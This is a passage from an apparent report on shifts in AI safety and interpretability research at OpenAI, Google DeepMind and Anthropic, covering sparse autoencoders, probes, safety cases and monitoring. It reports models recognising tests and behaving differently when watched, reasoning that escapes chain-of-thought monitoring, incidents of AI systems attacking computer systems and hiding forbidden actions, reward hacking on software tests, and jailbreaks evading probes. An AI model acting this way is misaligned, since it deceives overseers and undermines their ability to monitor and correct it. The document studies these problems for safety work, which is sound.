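David Robinson left at about the same time and published his reasons in The Atlantic on October 3. Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) reports that he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led transparency work on the safety team. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) adds that he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches.

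Robinson blamed the culture more than the rules. OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this method "guarantees periodic failures". He argued that these failures grow with the models' abilities, and he wanted safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI answered that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

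The record supports OpenAI on the pauses, but it also supports much of Robinson's argument. The September pause followed a failure, as he would have predicted. OpenAI took the August measures partly in response to the break-in and partly as a precaution, because it had seen early signs of Astra's hacking ability before releasing it.

His essay also complicates the argument over whether safety staff should work inside launch teams or separately. He complained that the company was rushing from one launch to the next, and safety staff who join the launch teams take on their deadlines. Yet he did not propose reorganisation as the solution. Aviation uses both arrangements. Engineers design for safety from the start, and separate inspectors can ground an aircraft.

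### Safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI had begun to borrow from the same industries before Robinson's essay appeared. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argued that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The most demanding form of this documentation is a safety case, a comprehensive argument, backed by evidence, about the risk a system poses. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" because researchers understand new AI models less well than engineers understand aircraft or reactors.

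On November 18 the company described a more concrete procedure in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and external release. Before a model can move to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring a model, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. OpenAI then depends more on the model's alignment, so it tests alignment before allowing this use. Outside testers also examine the most capable models before public release.

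These reviews could give OpenAI some of the benefits of both arrangements. Researchers with detailed knowledge can collect the evidence during development, and the review creates a fixed point at which somebody can refuse. The benefits depend largely on who has that power. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage, and a safety committee on the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The word "may" allows for a review that never reaches the advisory group, in which case people under pressure to release a model could be the ones who approve it.

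Any employee can also propose an incident for publication, and if colleagues disagree about disclosing it, the advisory group decides. This lets staff outside the safety teams raise a failure, though some may hesitate to do so after the October firings.

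## Google DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders

In spring 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported that their main method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), had performed worse than a much simpler tool on a practical task, and they turned to other work. In December they also gave up the larger goal that SAEs had served. The researchers chose this change themselves, whereas executives made most of the decisions described so far. The team survived, so this was a redirection, and the researchers explained it in unusual detail.

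### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret activations one neuron at a time, the simplest approach. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

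The usual explanation is superposition. A model needs more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons and lets the patterns overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as only a few concepts are active at once. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the idea as

$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\mathbf{f}_j$$

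Here $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of $n$ activations, $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the pattern for one concept, called a feature, and $a_j$ is how strongly that feature is active. There are far more features than activations, but at any moment nearly all the $a_j$ are zero.

An SAE is a small network that works backwards from $\mathbf{x}$ to an estimate of the features, in two steps:

$$\mathbf{z}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{enc}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=W_{dec}\,\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

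The encoder multiplies the activations by a table of learned weights, adds a learned offset and sets every negative result to zero. The output, $\mathbf{z}$, is typically 16 to 64 times as long as $\mathbf{x}$, and each number in it is the strength of one candidate feature. The decoder rebuilds the activations from those strengths, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is the SAE's estimate of one feature's pattern. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over a great many activations:

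$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations (3, 4.1), and the SAE has three features, with patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features, at strengths 3 and 4.1, reproduce the activations exactly. The third feature alone, at strength 5, gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.01. With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is 0.1 × 7.1 = 0.71 for the exact version and 0.01 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.51 for the approximate one, so training favours the single feature. With $\lambda=0.001$, the losses are 0.0071 and 0.015, so training favours the exact version. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active.

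After training an SAE, researchers look at the texts that activate each feature and try to label it. Early SAEs on small models produced features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Much of the appeal for safety work was that researchers didn't have to specify the concepts in advance, so an SAE might reveal a dangerous concept that no one had thought to test for.

### What the team expected in 2024

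Neel Nanda, who leads the team, wrote in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) that the team's two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. That August the team released Gemma Scope, a publicly downloadable set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models.

The researchers hoped sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would turn any activation into a short list of readable concepts. A complete and accurate list would make most other interpretability work far easier, including checking a model for deception. But nobody had a list of a model's true features to compare with, so the team judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed the activations with a given number of active features.

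That score was hard to interpret. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when researchers splice one of the best SAEs into a model, so that later layers receive the rebuilt activations, the model's predictions usually become as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Nanda replied that this seemed true, though he thought the conversion into compute was difficult. He added that researchers did not know how to evaluate an SAE's quality.

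In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. His team had been improving a number without knowing whether the improvement helped. He said things changed when the researchers stopped asking whether they were on track to fully decompose the model and asked what they could do with the technique.

### The test on harmful requests

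In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if SAEs were going to be useful for ambitious safety work, they should already make some practical task easier. They chose the task of detecting when a user is asking for something harmful, even if the request includes a jailbreak, which is text designed to get around a model's refusals.

The standard tool for detecting harmful prompts is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and classifies the prompt as harmful if the total is high enough. Because it uses every activation, it can also pick up accidental patterns in its training prompts. A probe that uses only a few readable SAE features has less opportunity to do that, so the researchers expected it to hold up better on unfamiliar prompts.

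The DeepMind researchers trained the probes on harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety test, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they added four jailbreaks to harmful prompts and made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The unfamiliar set came from different sources and used two other jailbreaks and two other innocent disguises, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 prompts, the validation set 1,014 and the unfamiliar set 3,850. The probes read activations from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2.

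The score was AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Probe | Prompts like the training set | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit even the training prompts | Below the linear probe, though the best came close in some cases |
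| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | About 0.002 lower than on the activations | About 0.048 lower than on the activations |

The researchers had expected the SAE probes to underperform the baseline on familiar prompts and perhaps outperform it on unfamiliar ones, but the probes with about 20 features did roughly the opposite.

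The Gemma Scope SAEs may have done worse than the linear probe because they were trained on web text rather than conversations, and so missed features that matter in chat. The team trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones on it. It also tried resetting some features before fine-tuning and adding harmful prompts to the training data. Chat data closed about half the gap to the linear probe, and the choice of method made little difference.

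SAEs did help the researchers find flaws in the dataset. One of the features that best separated the two sets of prompts responded to question marks, which appeared only in the harmless set. The researchers removed this difference and others like it before the final test. The linear probes also benefited from the cleaner data, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, although other researchers had found similar flaws in datasets without using SAEs.

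Smith and colleagues wrote that these results were disheartening but would not on their own have changed their plans. Other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for steering models and for making them forget dangerous knowledge. One group had compared probes on many datasets and found that those using SAEs rarely did better than the others, mainly when the labels were very unreliable and perhaps when data was scarce. The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment". It planned to study how training changes a model, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. It thought the field had over-invested in SAEs but still considered them useful for exploring puzzling behaviour. It said it might return to them if someone made progress on their main flaws.

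The method was still improving when the team stopped working on it. The same write-up describes a new training penalty that largely removed features that fire on more than about a tenth of all tokens. These features are a known nuisance and often make no sense to people inspecting them. When a reader questioned the penalty, one of the researchers replied that they would probably have checked the idea more thoroughly if they had been continuing with SAEs.

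### Whether the test was fair

Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire was among the first to object. He argued on X that methods which find concepts without being told what to look for are the only way to learn something new. Nanda agreed that discovery was still a promising use, but said that the original hopes had included a crisp and complete list of concepts, and that the team had tested that hope. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, copied the exchange beneath the write-up.

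Marks thought the team had tested a hypothesis about classifiers, namely that they generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, and that the hypothesis had failed. If so, the result counted against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs. Even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, with nothing missing, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might still do no better on unfamiliar prompts, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Smith and colleagues had already partly conceded this, writing that they no longer knew whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe.

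Nanda answered that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. Several practical tests had failed, SAEs had shown many flaws, and their successes were either narrow or about discovery. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, good uses for them should not be so hard to find. He would have accepted an SAE probe that was slightly worse than a linear one, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had missed the right concepts. Arthur Conmy, another of the researchers, said he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and had moved towards other work.

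Marks is probably right about the probes built on a few features. The last row of the table is harder for him to explain, because a linear probe on the reconstruction can use everything the SAE retained. That probe still did worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE had lost relevant information that a perfect SAE would have kept.

The debate also clarified where SAEs might help. Marks wanted tests in which a person reads the features and removes the ones a classifier should not use. He had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had learned to rely on gender. Removing the gender-related features worked even without data that separated gender from profession. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text had since been found to work well too, which weakened the example. Another reader suggested that a model's concept of harm might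 differ a little from the one in the datasets. On that view, the fair test of an SAE is whether it helps predict what the model will do, such as refuse a request.

### Proxy tasks

Nanda had already moved away from the hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models by July 2025, when Robert Wiblin interviewed him. The team announced this change on December 1 in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It would now choose problems based on how much they matter to whether AGI turns out well, even if the work didn't look like interpretability.

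The team gave two kinds of reason. It was disappointed with its own and other people's progress towards fully understanding models. It also thought that models now showed behaviour safety researchers had long worried about, such as recognising tests, so researchers could study it directly and had less need to guess.

The method starts with a "North Star", an intermediate goal on the way to safe AGI. Researchers usually cannot test this goal directly because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task they can measure on a current model. They ask whether success at the task would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal, then try the simplest techniques first. The team still allows curiosity-driven work, but aims to check after about two weeks whether it has led to anything a proxy task can confirm.

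The main example came from Anthropic, whose staff tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and found that its rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. The North Star, or ultimate goal, is to stop models acting differently when they are tested, and the proxy task is to suppress one such behaviour in one existing model.

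Anthropic's researchers wrote two prompts, one suggesting that the model was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted the model's activations on one prompt from those on the other to get a steering vector, a direction in the activations that roughly represents "this is a test". Subtracting that vector while the model ran raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%. In 2024, the DeepMind team would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier, but SAEs did not beat the vector from a single pair of prompts.

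The 8% needs careful interpretation because the vector might also contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could cause bad conduct that the model would never have shown otherwise. The DeepMind researchers did not think this had happened, but said it should be ruled out. They also warned against relying too heavily on any proxy. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now" would score well on a test made of such cases but fail on a model that deceives more carefully.

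Proxy tasks are this team's closest equivalent to CASP, the contest AlphaFold competed in. They give quick and fairly objective results, but only about a current model, and the researchers have to judge how far those results apply to future models.

Google DeepMind's team also answered several criticisms. It acknowledged that it might be sacrificing breakthroughs for quick wins, and said its members disagreed about the right balance. The team thought some researchers should keep pursuing basic science, but that most were already drawn to it. It said that, strictly speaking, it was giving up on complete reverse-engineering but not on safe AGI. It also denied that it was trying to prove its usefulness to Google, and said it had a lot of freedom to pursue long-term work. The new direction did suit Google, which could use the results in its products, but that motive is only inferred, and the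 experiments are enough to explain the change.

One commenter thanked Nanda for writing the announcement and added, "Most people pivot quietly." The staff mostly stayed, unlike the people who wrote the Superalignment team's best-known paper. Six of the eight people who wrote up the negative results also signed *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* about eight months later. Some people changed fields, though. By June 2026, Conmy was working on post-training, the later stages of a model's training, to align Gemini better.

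### Linear probes in Gemini

The linear probe's score of 0.999 also needed checking, since the test prompts were short and came from a few datasets. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks did badly on long prompts when they were trained on short ones.

A basic linear probe scores each token and averages the scores:

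$$f(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{x}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_j$ holds the activations at token $j$, and $\mathbf{w}$ holds the learned weights. If somebody hides a 50-token harmful request in a 10,000-token document, the request contributes only 0.5% of the average. The researchers designed probes that pick out the highest-scoring token or short stretch of text, so harmless material does not dilute the signal. Training on long prompts would also have helped, but it cost more than ten times as much for similar results.

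Google DeepMind's best probes were about as accurate as using Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Accuracy improved further when the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the language model. Google has put such probes into public versions of Gemini. They do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting their prompts to evade them, and jailbreaks remain a weakness.

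The redirected research produced a working safeguard within a year of the negative results, which is fast for safety research. The safeguard is a probe that detects requests for hacking help, so it guards against people who misuse a model. It does not catch a model that is itself deceptive, which was part of the original hope for SAEs.

### SAEs after the retreat

Work on SAEs continued at Google. In October 2025, half a year after the negative results, Nanda co-authored Hussein, Raval and colleagues' *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an introduction to the technique for general readers. Three weeks after its December announcement, the team released Gemma Scope 2, a similar set of tools for newer models. Research fellows at Anthropic were still developing SAEs in June 2026, when the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described SAEs as a valuable tool.

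Evidence against the more ambitious claims kept growing, however. Real models come with no list of their true features, so Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. They encoded 3,200 features in lists of 100 numbers, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on the result. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four kinds recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variation in the data, a respectable result on the usual measure. The fourth kind, which keeps a fixed number of features active for every input, recovered 43% of the features, and 99.9% when all features were equally common, so the design of the SAE matters a good deal.

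Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations from Gemma 2 to compare ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had fixed some weights at random values or kept them close to their initial values.

| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well people or models can describe the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
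| Changing one fact in the model without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The result shows that the standard measures, the kind researchers had been trying to improve in 2024, barely distinguish trained SAEs from partly random ones. It doesn't prove that trained SAEs find nothing real, because in one of the partly random versions each pattern could still turn by up to about 37 degrees from its starting direction, which leaves some room for learning.

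### A return to neurons

In autumn 2026 researchers at Goodfire questioned the reason for building SAEs. Cammarata, who had once believed in superposition, now argues that the field misread the early evidence for it. In the image model that had supplied much of that evidence, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. He attributes this to the model's architecture and weak tools. He found that with ordinary improvements to the architecture and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis and thinks it extends to most neurons in today's largest language models.

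*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people can describe neurons in language models concisely and predict when they will fire. McGrath, who had defended the search for new concepts in the 2025 exchange, is a co-author. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in good news about the field, but some support has come from outside the company. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), who did their research in a fellowship program at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. The output can show what a neuron's triggers have in common when they seem unrelated. For example, one neuron in a Llama model fires both for a password-cracking program and for the author of a Gospel, and it contributes the word "John" in both cases.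 In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

The claim is still in dispute. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) reports that Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. If Cammarata is right, DeepMind's researchers were right to leave SAEs, and for a more basic reason than they knew, because there was much less to untangle than everyone had assumed. But they may have given up on full understanding shortly before it became more practical. The failure of SAEs was stronger evidence against that method than against the possibility of full understanding. Anthropic's interpretability team has nonetheless made a similar shift towards near-term safety work. Lindsey's *Interpretability team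 priorities update* (2026) announced the shift ten days after Shone and Dunlap published their results.

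## Anthropic's interpretability team turns to near-term safety work

Anthropic's interpretability team pursued full understanding for longer than Google DeepMind's did. Chris Olah began the effort at OpenAI and took it to Anthropic, which he helped found in 2021. In December 2026 the team announced that full understanding was no longer its main goal.

### One program at two labs

In 2019 Olah and Nick Cammarata were working at OpenAI on InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. They hoped to understand it by working out what each neuron responds to and then examining the connections between them. One neuron, for example, detects cars, using input mainly from neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. The connections favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Olah's group called such a set of connected neurons a circuit and explained the approach in *Zoom In* (2020).

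Deeper in the network, the car signal seemed to spread into several neurons that detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata concluded that the network was storing one concept in neurons used for unrelated ones. This was the idea behind superposition and later behind SAEs. Cammarata now thinks they misread the circuit, and says he never saw another like it.

Olah was one of seven former OpenAI researchers who founded Anthropic, according to Longterm Wiki. The research line moved with him, but some of the people working on it stayed at OpenAI. One of them, Cammarata, started a project there in 2023 that used language models to explain individual neurons. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

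At Anthropic the group switched from images to language. Its first major paper, in 2021, compared the task to turning a finished computer program back into readable source code. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, quotes the group's hope of "perhaps even anticipating the safety problems" of models that nobody had built yet. Neel Nanda, who later led DeepMind's team, co-wrote the paper. It explained very small language models, some of which had learned to find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict the word that had followed it.

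The group then turned to superposition, and in 2022 it showed that small artificial networks can store more concepts than they have neurons. In 2023 it trained an SAE on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Raters could not guess what the median neuron did and gave it 0 out of 14, but most of the SAE's features made sense to them. One feature represented God, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*. A year later the group extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When the researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in almost every answer.

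In March 2025 the team introduced circuit tracing, which Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes as a way to follow a model's computation step by step on a single prompt. For example, when the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could see that it represented Texas before it answered Austin. They wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

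The team was studying ever larger models but explaining a smaller part of each. Anthropic's leadership was still optimistic, and in April 2025 chief executive Dario Amodei expected an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, according to *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). Hendrycks and Hiscott thought the field had produced little insight despite years of effort, and blamed its founding assumption that simple mechanisms can explain such a complex system. The field still attracted money and people, and according to Wiblin it had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years.

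### The reasons given in December 2026

Jack Lindsey, a researcher on Anthropic's interpretability team, published the team's new priorities on December 3. The team had mainly worked on a long-term program to break models into interpretable parts and describe how those parts work together. Lindsey writes that over the past year it had moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and had also taken up new ways of describing a model's thinking that do not start from its smallest parts. This was a redirection, since the team still exists, and most of it happened before the announcement.

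Lindsey's first reason is that safety staff need interpretability now to understand misaligned behaviour and to catch it during training and use. Behavioural tests can show that a model did something wrong, but they often can't show why.

The second reason is that models are getting harder to monitor. Labs usually watch a model by reading its answers and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Lindsey calls this black-box monitoring, and it works poorly if the important reasoning never appears in writing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A day before Lindsey's update, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).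 In its own tests, AISI found that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. AISI does not sell AI models, so its agreement with the two companies is useful evidence.

The third reason is a series of incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had to find out what its models were "thinking" when they acted, and which details of the situation had influenced them. Lindsey's team worked extensively on these investigations, including one into an incident during AISI's testing. Few outsiders could have done this work, because it requires access to the model's activations.

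The team also wants to predict how training will generalise, meaning how it will affect behaviour in situations it did not cover. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests might learn to write good code or to cheat on the tests. The two can look identical during training but lead to very different behaviour afterwards.

These are good reasons to do interpretability research, but not all of them favour near-term work. If models increasingly reason in ways nobody can read, a complete account of how they work becomes more valuable. The argument for near-term work also depends on the assumptions that partial tools can help soon and that a complete account would come too late.

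### What changes and what stays

The team no longer treats full decomposition as its main goal, but it still does some basic science. Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, stresses that the team still studies how models form concepts, organise information and apply what they have learned to new situations.

The new monitoring work relies on white-box methods, which inspect activations directly. One of them, the natural language autoencoder, resembles an SAE but uses ordinary text in place of a list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model. One copy learns to describe a set of activations $\mathbf{x}$ in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from the description alone:

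$$\mathbf{x}\;\xrightarrow{\text{first copy}}\;\text{description}\;\xrightarrow{\text{second copy}}\;\hat{\mathbf{x}}$$

Training rewards both copies for making $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ close to $\mathbf{x}$. A description that leaves out important information makes it harder for the second copy to reconstruct $\mathbf{x}$, so the descriptions become more informative. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

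The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. One of the authors, Dan Mossing, had worked with Cammarata on OpenAI's 2023 neuron project, so people were still bringing this research from OpenAI to Anthropic long after Olah left.

A second tool, the J-lens, came out in July 2026. It estimates how a small change in the activations at a middle layer would affect the model's later processing, averages these estimates over many positions in text, and uses the result to translate activations into words. The team used it to study a set of internal patterns it calls the J-space. Bergmann (2026) explains in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* that Anthropic compared these patterns to one prominent model of conscious thought, and that many people misread the comparison as a claim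 that Claude is conscious. By October, a project in Anthropic's fellowship program had improved the lens. The original weighted every position equally, including some that added only noise. The new version groups similar activations, makes a separate estimate for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

Neither tool is ready to be the main defence against a misbehaving model. According to Sina, Anthropic considers white-box monitoring too unreliable for that, though it can catch problems that black-box monitoring misses. The team also traces the causes of bad behaviour by changing the context, running the model again and looking for the parts of the network involved. AI research agents have made some early progress in finding them.

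The older methods remain in use. In November 2025 researchers at Anthropic put 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered them all correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. They found that features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature and turned the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. The researchers needed features from the long-term program to answer this immediate safety question. In May 2026 the team was still studying how to predict which features will change a model's behaviour.

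### The case for full understanding

In December 2025, the same month as DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the older goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao, who had trained SAEs on GPT-4, gave two main reasons. The first is that behaviour is often not enough to determine what a model is doing, for example whether it is scheming against its developers. Gao compared behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. With a real debugger, a programmer can see many wrong assumptions at once.

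His other reason is that AGI will probably differ a good deal from today's models, and a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Researchers who know why it works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail.

Gao also denied that the work lacks a way to measure progress. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, so researchers use weaker tests and move to stricter ones as their methods improve. He admitted that this creates poor incentives, because a more rigorous result may look no more impressive than an older one.

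His main evidence was OpenAI's work on sparse circuits, which trains new models with few connections so that their circuits are easier to isolate. In 2022, other researchers had explained how a small language model picks the right name to complete a sentence. Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words, with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Their explanation also left out the model's other main components. Gao's team at OpenAI explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

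To check a circuit, researchers replace the activation $a_i$ of every component outside it with an average over some set of texts $D$:

$$a_i(x)\;\rightarrow\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x'\in D}a_i(x')$$

If the model still behaves the same way, the circuit probably contains the parts that matter. The 2022 study averaged over examples of the same task, and those averages can leak information that all the examples share. OpenAI averaged over the whole range of training text, which is a harder test.

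The comparison somewhat favors the newer work, because OpenAI built its models to be interpretable, while the 2022 researchers explained an existing one. Gao acknowledged this but guessed that the method could extend to existing models. He also noted that neurons picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. He hoped to produce a fully interpretable GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

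One commenter doubted that the goal was coherent, because a capable model absorbs more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Answering one question at a time does not avoid the problem, since an explanation is certain only if nothing elsewhere in the model contradicts it. The commenter saw little reason to call the work more ambitious than DeepMind's if researchers settle for fairly robust explanations, but still wanted most of these projects to continue because they seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

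The more practical reply is that AI development will continue in the meantime. Counting from April 2025, Amodei's five to ten years end between 2030 and 2035, and companies already use models that hide some of their reasoning. Nanda's proxy tasks at least give results on today's models. Gao could answer that partial methods will also fail at some point, perhaps when the stakes are highest. Both arguments support having some people on each kind of work, but they don't establish how many.

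### Who still pursues it

Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, part of a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time equivalents work on reverse-engineering models. It lists Gao and Olah, along with David Bau and Yonatan Belinkov, who lead university groups. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* estimates that 30 to 60 work on alternative approaches, including pragmatic work. Both estimates cover work up to December 2025, so they miss most of Anthropic's shift.

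As of late 2026, Goodfire, where Cammarata now works, is the most visible supporter of the older goal. From early checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron directions he examined have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how billions of connections produce an answer.

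Goodfire has plenty of money for this work. It raised $50 million in April 2025 and reached a valuation of $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to Longterm Wiki. In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times that summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to explain the company's security breaches. Similar incidents had led Anthropic's team towards shorter-term work, but urgency can also bring money to people who seek full understanding if a buyer expects useful results soon.

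### Urgency and commercial pressure

Anthropic needs audits and monitoring to release its models, so the new priorities help its business as well as its safety work. That makes the motives hard to separate. Lindsey's stated reasons all concern safety, and a commercial motive is only an inference. Whatever the motive, a researcher who spends the year investigating incidents has less time to decompose models.

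A shift towards urgent safety work probably does less damage at first than a cut made for commercial reasons. When Meta laid off its protein group, it lost the group's skills. Anthropic's researchers still study the inside of models, have access to the newest ones, and use many of the same tools. They could return to full decomposition much more easily than OpenAI could rebuild a robotics team.

It is harder to say when the team would return to its long-term program. A commercial reason can disappear when a company has more money or sees a new market, but Lindsey's reasons are likely to grow stronger as models improve. More capable models may hide more of their reasoning and cause more serious incidents, and each new model will need another audit. A team that waits for the urgent work to end may never go back.

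An argument from urgency is also more likely than cost-cutting to persuade researchers elsewhere to change direction. Meta's wish to save money gave few protein researchers at other institutions a reason to stop. But when Google DeepMind announced its change of direction, it called on other researchers to join it, and people who care about safety have good reason to listen. If enough of them agree, many institutions could lose staff working on the older goal at the same time, even without budget cuts.

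The delay may matter less than it seems if AI agents can take over much of the work. Another commenter on Gao's essay thought researchers should judge these projects by what ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour, could achieve. Agents might do that work in less time, but people would still need to know which explanations to trust, and they learn that partly by doing the research themselves.

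## MIRI: a nonprofit that dropped its own research program

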